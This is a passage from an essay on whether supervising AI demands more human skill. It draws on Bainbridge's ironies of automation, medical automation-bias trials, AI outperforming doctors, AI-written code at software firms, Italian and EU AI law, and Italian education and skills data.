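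Automation also removes the practice that prepared her for those moments. Physical skills fade without use, so after years of monitoring, someone who once ran the plant by hand may be a beginner again when she takes the controls. Her knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. New operators may never build that knowledge, since it comes from trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An operator usually has to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than average, though automation has left her with less.

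Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because its decisions are better than the operator's, she also has no good way of knowing which of them to reject. Bainbridge called her job "an impossible task".

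Bainbridge's final irony, the closest to Mattarella's sentence, is that the most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to intervene, so their operators get the least practice and may need the most training. Her remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and machines designed to fail obviously.

Bainbridge supported her argument with scattered studies and did not measure how much ability supervision takes. Some of her argument also depends on time pressure. An operator may have seconds to stabilise a reactor, whereas a lawyer can spend all afternoon checking a contract, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. But AI models' failures are less obvious than those of the machines she studied, because a wrong diagnosis can read just as fluently as a right one.

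### When a better system lets more errors through

A supervisor who loses practice could let more errors through even after the AI improves. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which is 20 errors. A practised supervisor who catches 80 per cent of the errors lets four through. The company then installs a better system that gets only 1 per cent wrong, which is 10 errors. If the supervisor is now out of practice and catches only 40 per cent, she lets six through.

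| AI error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Share the supervisor catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 1% | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 1% | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 40% | 3 |

The last row supports the optimists. If the AI keeps improving, it eventually makes up for the weaker supervisor, in this example once its error rate falls below about 0.67 per cent. At an error rate of 1 per cent, she would need to catch only 60 per cent of the errors to keep the total at four, less than she caught before. So the example shows that losing ability can be dangerous, but not that supervision takes more ability than it used to.

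Governing AI would take more human ability only if the errors that remain as it improves were harder to catch. This is likely in many fields, because developers can most easily remove the errors that people notice. A supervisor who once caught 80 per cent of the obvious mistakes might catch far fewer of the subtle ones with the same skill, so she would need to become better at her job to stay equally useful.

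### Doctors with faulty advice

A supervisor may also fail because she accepts the machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias has led people in aviation and in monitoring tasks to miss problems that an automatic system did not flag and to act on its wrong advice. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the screen design and whether the person is accountable for the result.

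Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI models, which included how to evaluate their output. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

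Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 per cent.

Automation bias probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because no group in the trial worked without AI. A doctor who spotted every planted error and ignored the advice would still have had less help than a colleague with good advice, and would probably have scored lower.

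A Spanish experiment, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), came closer to separating the two. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others it ran in the background where the doctor couldn't see it, so the researchers knew how often doctors made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions.

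When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake 38.8 per cent of the time if the assistant was hidden and 55.8 per cent if it was visible. The 17-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how often the assistant misled doctors, but with so few of them it could be due to chance. Overall the assistant helped, as doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with it and 62.3 per cent without it. Cusacovich and colleagues had chosen difficult cases and barred the doctors from looking anything up. One of the three researchers was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

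Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. The very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong, but they resisted better because they had more knowledge, which is good evidence that Mattarella's "preparation" helps.

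People don't always trust AI too much. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot study in which the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they reported trusting them less. It contrasts this result with 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI, and relied more on its correct advice than on its mistakes. The dermatologists may have had better grounds for disagreeing because they were specialists judging images in their own field.

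Designers have tried to make errors easier to catch. Bainbridge wanted computers to reach decisions by methods that an operator could follow, and some modern systems give a visual or written explanation with each recommendation. But in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased advice. The AI can also withhold its prediction in some cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this helped overall but increased false negatives, where clinicians missed a condition the patient had.

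The most encouraging figures come from a lung pathology trial in which specialists examined tissue with and without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses made with the AI's help. In 477 of them (9.1 per cent), the pathologist had been wrong alone but was right with the AI. In 32 (0.6 per cent), the pathologist had been right alone but was wrong with the AI, and only 12 of those cases involved adopting the AI's mistake.

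The AI's advice, then, did a lot of good and very little harm. But as supervisors, the pathologists caught few of its errors. The AI was wrong 120 times, and in 93 of those cases the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis. They therefore stopped at most 27 errors, or fewer than one in four, which is worse than the out-of-practice supervisor in the invented example. The AI had misled them in only 12 of the 93 cases, since in the other 81 they had also been wrong without it. Most of the cases the AI got wrong were also too hard for them, so catching its errors would have taken more ability than they had, even with no automation bias.

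### When the AI is better than its supervisor

If the AI is right far more often than the person checking it, the check may be useless or even harmful, because the person can overrule correct answers as well as wrong ones. If a system gets 10 cases in 1,000 wrong, a supervisor who corrects four of those errors but overrules five of the 990 correct answers raises the total number of errors to 11.

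AI systems have reached this level on some tests of diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the subject of Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), coordinates AI models to work through a case in steps. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) explains that the system starts with limited information, chooses which questions to ask and tests to order, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate model holds the case file and reveals only the information MAI-DxO requests.

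On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time. Physicians were right 36 per cent of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent.

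Suppose one of these physicians checked MAI-DxO's work on 100 of the hard cases, and her mistakes were unrelated to the system's. The system alone would be right in about 53 cases, and the physician alone in about six. If she overruled the system whenever she disagreed with it, the number of correct diagnoses would fall from 83 to about 36. To raise it to 89, she would have to recognise which six of her disagreements were justified, and that takes more than being a good diagnostician. The real number is probably lower than six, because cases that are hard for the system are often hard for people too.

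The cases were simulated, and each physician worked alone, whereas physicians in a hospital can call in specialists. Nobody yet knows whether the system would improve patients' health, and Microsoft plans to compare it with physicians in a Boston hospital. But a 47-point lead is unlikely to disappear entirely in real hospital conditions.

AI has also overtaken experts at deciding which experiment to try next, a task that many people expected to remain with researchers. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code so that coding skill could not affect the comparison. The best human attempt used an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison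 included 24 experts, with at least two attempting each problem, and a run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as a run by an expert.

Mathematics challenges Mattarella's warning in a different way, because software can check the work. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The human proof that lists them all runs to about 15,000 pages, and hardly anybody could check it from beginning to end. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, took 24 days to translate it into steps that a computer could verify. They also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The result is more reliable than any human reading of the proof, and a mathematician can rely on it without being able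 to follow every page.

### Do people still improve the result?

In several medical trials, doctors did better with AI than without it but no better than AI working alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested 70 American doctors on written cases based on real patients. Doctors with conventional resources scored 75 per cent. Those who consulted AI first scored 85 per cent, and those who saw the AI's opinion after forming their own scored 82 per cent. The AI alone scored 87 per cent according to the paper's results section and 90 per cent according to its abstract. Neither figure differs reliably from the doctors' scores with AI, partly because the AI's score is based on only 30 answers.

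The trial was a response to earlier work in which doctors using an AI model had done significantly worse than the model alone. Everett and colleagues got better results by having the AI set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, but there was no sign that doctors using the AI outperformed the AI alone.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, which found that people working with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone less often than researchers had expected. One reason is that people trust the AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78 per cent of them. Its advice did not improve their readings on average, because they gave it too little weight. The lung pathologists also seem to have given the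 AI too little weight. Their diagnoses with AI were right in about 91 per cent of cases, while the AI's own were right in about 98 per cent, assuming that the trial judged both by the same standard.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study of radiologists, proposed that AI read the cases where its confidence was high and doctors read the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure. This would probably be more accurate than having a doctor check everything. But it would also recreate Bainbridge's irony almost exactly, because doctors would keep the hardest cases and lose the easy ones from which they learned to recognise what is normal. A hospital that adopted the proposal would have to provide that practice another way.

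The comparisons also leave out some human work. In Everett's trial, the AI started from a record made by somebody who had already examined the patient and ordered the tests. If a doctor overlooks a rash or fails to ask about a recent journey, the AI may reason perfectly from the wrong facts. Perhaps people will contribute most by supplying good information and should stop second-guessing the AI's conclusion. Gathering that information still takes clinical skill, but it is a different job from supervising the AI.

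### What a proof checker leaves undone

Most professions have nothing like a proof checker. A lawyer may not find out whether a clause was sound until a court interprets it ten years later, and a head teacher may never find out whether a different timetable would have been better. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that automation bias is stronger where an answer is difficult to verify. People therefore tend to defer most where they have no other check.

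Even in mathematics, the software checks only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend by the theorem. For the classification of finite simple groups, that person must understand group theory but only has to read the statement and its definitions, instead of 15,000 pages of proof. This still takes advanced ability, though from far fewer people.

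People must also decide what AI should work on, and recent tests suggest that they still have an advantage there. TasteVal gave its models the problem to solve, so it did not test this choice. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5's choices matched those of experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher and the 50 per cent expected by chance.

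Both the safety test and a related one, *IdeaTaste* (2026), use human choices as the standard. *IdeaTaste* asked models to propose research using papers up to 2025, then scored them on how closely their proposals matched what researchers published in 2026. The models did well on broad directions and much worse on concrete approaches. However, this scoring would penalize a model for proposing a better idea than anyone in the field had. The tests show that AI does not yet choose as experts do, but they do not show that it chooses badly. The gap may not last, since Sherburn estimates that leading models' efficiency at experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

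Somebody also has to answer for the result, however capable AI becomes. If a hospital's AI misses a tumour, the patient is entitled to an explanation and perhaps compensation, and software can't be struck off or pay damages. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but being in charge doesn't give that person the ability to do the job. Bainbridge described monitoring as very boring and very responsible work that offers no chance to acquire the qualities it requires. A doctor who signs 200 AI reports a day without time to examine them takes the blame but has little control. To be responsible in more than name, she needs enough knowledge to question a report and enough authority to stop using the system.

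### From writing code to directing it

Software engineers have probably moved further than any other profession from doing the work to governing it. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work, and each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

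Anthropic sells Claude and benefits from impressive figures, though a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. The amount of code is also a poor measure of useful work. But even if only a tenth of the increase is real, the engineers cannot be reading every line as carefully as they once read their own. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day rereading her code would need 45 hours to reread the new volume.

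Engineers have to supervise in some other way. They can describe precisely what the program should do, write tests it must pass, have one AI model review another's code, and read closely only the parts where a mistake would be serious. Bainbridge expected something like this. She thought a person who cannot follow a computer's decisions in real time can only judge at a more general level whether they are acceptable.

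This work requires less typing and less memory for the details of a programming language, but more understanding of how a large system fits together and how it might fail. In the past, senior engineers needed that understanding more than junior ones did. Mattarella's word "greater" is accurate in that sense, because people now need a senior engineer's judgement much earlier in their careers. They also have fewer chances to develop it, as the AI users' weak debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial suggest.

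Even if governing AI takes more human ability, not every engineer needs more. A company might employ a few excellent supervisors and let AI do the rest, much as Axiom needed only a small staff to direct its agents. Average ability in the profession could then fall while the software improved. Whether that counts as governing AI well depends on whether the supervisors could handle a failure affecting everything they oversee, and on who would replace them when they retired.

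### Voters and lawmakers

Better AI helps a parliament less, because many of a parliament's decisions have no correct answer. Suppose AI reading scans without a radiologist would find more cancers overall but miss more in one group of patients. An accurate system could estimate both effects, but it couldn't settle how much extra risk that group should bear for the benefit of the others, because that depends on what people think is fair. Citizens who want a say in the decision need to understand that there is a trade-off, but they don't need to know how to read a scan.

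Sceptics could reply that democracies already govern nuclear power and new medicines, although few voters understand either. Parliaments delegate the technical work to agencies and judge the agencies by their results. Regulating AI may take more expertise than regulating medicines, because the same model can be used in a school, a bank and an army, and companies may replace it within months. But the agencies would need most of the additional ability. Mattarella's demand would then apply mainly to a few thousand officials, and the public would need only enough knowledge to tell whether those officials were doing their job.

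Delegation works only if the officials can judge a company's claims independently. Agencies that lack specialists must rely on companies for information about the companies' own products, and a parliament without knowledgeable members may not notice this reliance. AI models could help agencies and parliaments by explaining technical documents or finding gaps in a company's safety case. A minister who asks an AI model how strictly to regulate AI companies should still get a second opinion, because one of those companies probably built the model.

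## Are people gaining the ability he asks for?

Italy was short of the abilities Mattarella named well before generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) became common. Since then its pupils' scores have held steady while those in many other rich countries have fallen, and more Italians now have basic digital skills. The government has started to pay for AI training, but too recently for anyone to know whether it works.

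### Adults

The best figures on adults come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. For its *Survey of Adults Skills 2023*, 4,847 people aged 16 to 65 in Italy did exercises on a tablet in 2022 and 2023. The exercises covered literacy, numeracy and "adaptive problem solving", which means solving problems whose conditions may change along the way. Italy scored below the OECD average in all three.

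| | Lowest levels, Italy | Lowest levels, OECD | Highest levels, Italy | Highest levels, OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 35% | 26% | 5% | 12% |
| Numeracy | 35% | 25% | 6% | 14% |
| Adaptive problem solving | 46% | 29% | 1% | 5% |

People at the highest levels can evaluate long, dense texts and judge statistical claims critically, which is much of the work of checking an AI model's answer. People at the lowest levels of problem solving struggle with tasks that have several steps or require keeping track of several things at once. Someone at this level who asks an AI model to compare two mortgages may get more help from it than a banker would, but is also less likely to notice if it has left out a fee.

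Generative AI can't have caused this, because average scores in literacy and numeracy were about the same in 2011–12, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. The share of adults with low literacy did grow between the two surveys. Italians who were 44 to 54 at the time of the first survey also scored 18 points higher in literacy, on a 500-point scale, than people born in the same years did about eleven years later. We can't tell from the survey how much of that loss came from ageing itself and how much from lack of practice. The response rate was also only 29 per cent, though the OECD checked whether this had biased the results.

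Even Italian graduates scored lower in literacy than Finns who had finished only upper secondary school. Only 31.6 per cent of people aged 25 to 34 in Italy have a degree, compared with an EU average of 44.1 per cent, according to *Capitale umano e sociale* (2026), a chapter of the annual report by Istat, the national statistics office.

### Fifteen-year-olds

The OECD also tests 15-year-olds in a study called PISA, and published the 2025 results in September 2026. The scores below come mainly from *PISA 2025* (2026), a summary by INVALSI, the institute that runs Italy's national school tests.

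| | Italy, 2025 | OECD average, 2025 | Italy since 2022 | OECD average since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 474 | 461 | Stable | −14 |
| Mathematics | 468 | 463 | −3 (could be chance) | −9 |
| Science | 483 | 482 | Stable | Stable |

The OECD described Italy's results as about the same as in 2022. Italy's ranking rose mainly because other countries' results fell. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Italian pupils are making progress in science, reading and maths* (2026) quoted the education minister, Giuseppe Valditara, as saying that Italy was "becoming a major international benchmark". Holding steady was an achievement, but it falls short of the "greater" ability Mattarella asked for.

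Italian pupils' average score in mathematics has fallen 24 points since 2015. It had already dropped to 471 in 2022, so about 21 of those points were lost before ChatGPT existed. AI could explain only the last three points of the decline, and those may be due to chance.

Reading scores across the OECD give a pessimist stronger support. They fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, which the OECD (2026) equates to about a year and a half of learning. Half of that fall came after 2022, which fits the spread of AI models. But Italian reading scores did not fall, even though 47 per cent of Italian pupils said they used AI chatbots at least once a week to help them learn, against 46 per cent across the OECD. If chatbots were the main cause, Italian scores should have fallen too, unless Italian schools were doing something to make up for it.

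The OECD did find links between scores and the way pupils used AI. Pupils who said they did not use it to draft written assignments scored higher than those who said they did. Among frequent users, pupils who used AI to help them learn and had been taught to judge its output tended to score higher than those without such teaching. Neither link proves a cause, because weaker writers may be more tempted to let AI write for them, and better schools may be more likely to teach pupils to check its output. But both links fit the trials of AI tutors, where pupils learned more when they still had to do the thinking.

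Of the three parts of the science test, Italian pupils did relatively best at evaluating how researchers had designed a study, a strength that suits Mattarella's purpose. They did worse at solving problems with computational tools, scoring 490 against an international average of 500, and were 17 points below average in programming. If AI goes on writing more of the code, judging evidence well may prove more useful than programming.

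That ability is very unevenly spread. In the *licei*, Italy's academic high schools, 17 per cent of pupils fall below the basic level in mathematics, compared with 69 per cent in vocational institutes. Pupils in the north-west average 492 points and those in the south 437. Many vocational pupils will soon work with AI systems chosen by their employer, and most will start unable to do the sort of calculation that would expose a wrong result.

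PISA also has data relevant to Leo's worry that people may lose the desire to ask questions. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of Italian pupils who said they were curious about many different things fell by 5.7 percentage points, to 72 per cent. The share who said they put in extra effort when work gets hard fell by 3.6 points, to 58 per cent. Of the Italian statistics, these come closest to showing the kind of retreat Mattarella described, and they cover the years in which AI models spread.

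These are still weak evidence, because pupils were describing themselves and much else changed over those three years. For example, the share who talked with their parents every week about problems at school fell from 58 to 46 per cent. The share who thought school had been a waste of time also fell, which counts against a general loss of interest in learning.

Italy's own tests give a gloomier picture of older pupils. *Goal 4 Istruzione di qualità per tutti* (Cascioli, Baldazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50.8 per cent of final-year pupils fell short of the expected level in mathematics in 2024/25, up from 39.3 per cent in 2018/19. In Italian, the share rose from 35.7 to 48.3 per cent. The pandemic closed schools between those years, so the comparison cannot separate its effects from any that AI had. In the latest results, the share reaching the expected level in mathematics rose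 from 49 to 52 per cent in a year (INVALSI, 2026).

### Digital skills and AI use by age

The share of Italians with at least basic digital skills has risen, both overall and in every age group. The table gives the figures from Istat's *Cittadini e ICT* (2026).

| Age | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| 20–24 | 61.6% | 71.7% |
| 25–34 | 58.1% | 69.1% |
| 35–44 | 56.8% | 63.7% |
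| 45–54 | 48.9% | 58.6% |
| 55–59 | 42.4% | 49.1% |
| 60–64 | 34.2% | 41.0% |
| 65–74 | 19.4% | 27.4% |
| All, 16–74 | 45.9% | 54.3% |

The EU average is about six points higher than Italy's, and the EU's target for 2030 is 80 per cent. At its recent pace of about four points a year, Italy would reach roughly 75 per cent by then.

Istat calculates these shares from what people say they do online, so they don't measure how well anyone does it. To be included, a person needs basic skills in five areas. Online safety skills rose by 14.3 points, while skills in the other four areas rose by between two and five. When INVALSI tested a sample of second-year upper secondary pupils, between 84 and 91 per cent reached an adequate level in each of four areas (INVALSI, 2025). That is encouraging, but somebody who can protect a password may still be unable to tell whether an AI model has summarised a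 contract correctly.

Istat first asked about generative AI in 2025. In the previous three months, 51.2 per cent of people aged 14 to 19 had used it, and 43.1 per cent of those aged 20 to 24. Among everyone aged 16 to 74 the share was 19.9 per cent, compared with 32.7 per cent across the EU, and only Romania had a lower share. AI use has probably grown since, but in 2025 four Italians in five were not knowingly using generative AI, so it can hardly have weakened their minds by then.

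Among adults over 25, 32 per cent of graduates used AI, compared with 3.6 per cent of those who had left education after lower secondary school, so the people best equipped to check AI were also the ones using it most. Most non-users said they had no need of it, while about a fifth said they didn't know how to use it. AI use is much more common among teenagers, so more of its users are still learning what they need to know to check it.

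The share of firms with at least ten workers that use AI doubled in a year, from 8.2 to 16.4 per cent, according to Istat's *Imprese e ICT* (2025). A lack of suitable skills held back almost 60 per cent of the firms that had considered investing in AI and decided against it.

### What Italian law asks of people

Mattarella signed Italy's general law on AI, Law 132/2025, on 23 September 2025, the day after his school speech in Naples. In the text that Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), the state's official journal, published two days later, several articles reserve decisions for people:

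| Field | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Health | AI may support diagnosis and treatment, but the decision always belongs to the medical profession |
| Courts | Only a magistrate may interpret the law, assess facts and evidence, or issue rulings |
| Public offices | AI may assist, but a person decides and is solely responsible |
| Professions such as law | AI may do only supporting tasks, the professional's own intellectual work must prevail, and clients must learn which AI systems the professional uses |
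| Children under 14 | They need a parent's or guardian's consent to use AI |

The article on the professions comes close to banning the retreat Mattarella fears, but it would be hard to enforce. Suppose an AI model produces a contract in one minute and a lawyer spends ten minutes reading it. She spent more time on it, but the model did nearly all of the drafting, and a court would have to decide whether time or drafting determines whose intellectual work prevailed. A client who knows that she used AI still can't tell how carefully she read the contract.

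The articles on doctors, magistrates and officials leave the final decision to a person, but that person can still miss most of an AI system's errors, as the specialists in the lung pathology trial did.

Parental consent deals with access and personal data more than with learning. A 13-year-old with a parent's consent can copy her homework from a chatbot as easily as a 15-year-old, who can herself consent to the use of her data if it is explained clearly enough.

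The law also requires public offices to train the people who use AI and the justice minister to promote courses for magistrates. A new observatory at the labour ministry is to encourage training for workers and employers. But the public offices and the observatory must use their existing money and staff, so a town hall that pays for a course will have to cut something else.

### Training the teachers

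On 4 August 2026 the cabinet gave final approval to a decree on AI that includes 100 million euros for training teachers, according to Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026). La Tecnica della Scuola's *Scuola e Intelligenza Artificiale* reported that generative AI will also become part of upper secondary school courses. The decree appears to be the one that took effect on 23 October as Legislative Decree 179/2026, which La Tecnica della Scuola covered in *Intelligenza Artificiale a scuola*.

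The 100 million euros is small for the size of the task. Italy spent 88.95 billion euros of public money on education in 2024, according to Istat, so the sum is about a tenth of one per cent of a year's budget. Shared among roughly 900,000 state school teachers, it would come to about 110 euros each, which might pay for a short course on how chatbots work. Teachers would need more time, away from their classes, to learn to redesign a term's homework so that pupils can't have AI do all of it.

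The education ministry had already issued guidelines on AI in schools in 2025. They set out principles and a procedure for schools that want to introduce AI, but leave most decisions about tools and lessons to the schools. This gives confident head teachers room to experiment, but schools with little expertise are less likely to know how to use that freedom.

It is too soon to judge the results. The decree had been in force for about five weeks when Mattarella spoke, and pupils took the PISA tests more than a year before the decree. Counting how many teachers complete a course would reveal little. It would be better to train teachers first in some randomly chosen schools, then compare their pupils' unaided work with that of pupils elsewhere. The money is going to every part of the country anyway, so staggering the start would cost almost nothing extra.

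### The European duty to train staff

Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied since February 2025. In its original form, it requires companies that develop AI and organisations that use it to do their best to ensure that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy". The Act defines this as the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The level required depends on the person's training and on the people the system will affect, so a hospital should expect more of a radiologist than of a receptionist who uses AI to write letters.

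In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove this duty from companies. Instead, the Commission and national governments would only have encouraged them to train their staff. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 after the European Parliament and national governments renegotiated it.

Even the original Article 4 was weak. It required no exam or minimum hours of training, and the Act's own list of fines doesn't cover it, although member states can set penalties themselves. A company could probably satisfy it with an online course that employees click through in an afternoon. But it did give worried employees a rule to cite when they asked their managers for training.

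Another change in the Omnibus may matter more. It delays the AI Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or help decide who gets public benefits. Under these rules, organisations that use such systems must put someone with the necessary competence, training and authority in charge of oversight. This is the closest European law comes to Mattarella's demand, because whoever has the power to govern a system must also have the ability to do so. The rules were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

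Companies had argued that they could not comply until the technical standards were ready. That is a fair complaint about some of the rules, but an employer can find out whether the person checking an AI system understands the work it does without waiting for a standard.

### Who still wants to study computing and mathematics?

Laws and courses help only if people want to learn, and in the United States fewer students are choosing computing, which was until recently one of the fastest-growing subjects in higher education. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects data from American colleges. Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18 per cent of their students and graduate programmes 27 per cent, Business Standard reported in October 2026.

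*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all the respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so a later survey might well have found more pessimism.

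The respondents were answering about the future, and most of them may yet stay. People who were anxious about AI may also have been more likely to reply. But people don't get as far as a doctorate in mathematics by avoiding mental effort, so if AI is driving them away, the reason is probably not that they have become less willing to think.

### Jobs or loss of interest

Total undergraduate enrolment in the United States rose slightly in the same autumn that computing enrolment fell, so students seem to be choosing other subjects rather than giving up on study. Press reports link the fall to the disappearance of entry-level programming jobs. American computing enrolment also dropped for several years after the dot-com crash of 2000, then recovered when the jobs came back. Visa difficulties may also have contributed to the steeper fall in graduate programmes, since many of their students come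 from abroad.

Job prospects are probably the main reason for the fall in enrolment, but students' interest may have changed too. An 18-year-old may enjoy programming and still wonder why she should spend four years learning to do what a model does in minutes. She might turn down the degree even if it guaranteed her a salary, and not out of laziness. The enrolment figures don't distinguish her from someone who is only worried about finding work. It would help to know what the missing students chose instead. If they chose physics or engineering, they are still doing demanding work, whereas a move to easier courses would support Mattarella's fear more directly.

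There is no sign that Italians are withdrawing from study, although most of the figures are too old to settle the matter. According to Istat, the number of university students rose from about 1.7 million in 2014/15 to more than 2 million in 2023/24, even though the young population shrank. Most of the increase came from online universities, whose students are nearly 32 on average and mostly have jobs. Cascioli and colleagues report that the number of people graduating each year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics also rose between 2012 and 2023, from 15.3 to 22.4 per 1,000 men in their twenties and from 10.7 to 15.2 per 1,000 women of the same age. But nearly all of those graduates had chosen their subject before ChatGPT came out.

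Encouragingly, the share of Italians aged 18 to 24 who had left education with no more than a lower secondary certificate fell from 9.8 per cent in 2024 to 8.2 per cent in 2025. If young people thought AI had made learning pointless, more of them would presumably be leaving school early.

If jobs explain the American fall, the students are making a sensible choice for themselves, but the result could still be a retreat in Mattarella's sense. Companies that stop hiring junior programmers save money now, and students respond by studying something else. Ten years later there may be too few experienced engineers to check the code that AI writes, though no single company or student had a reason to prevent it. Urging young people to think harder won't change those incentives. Paying for trainee posts might, because students would then have a reason to learn the work they will later have to check.
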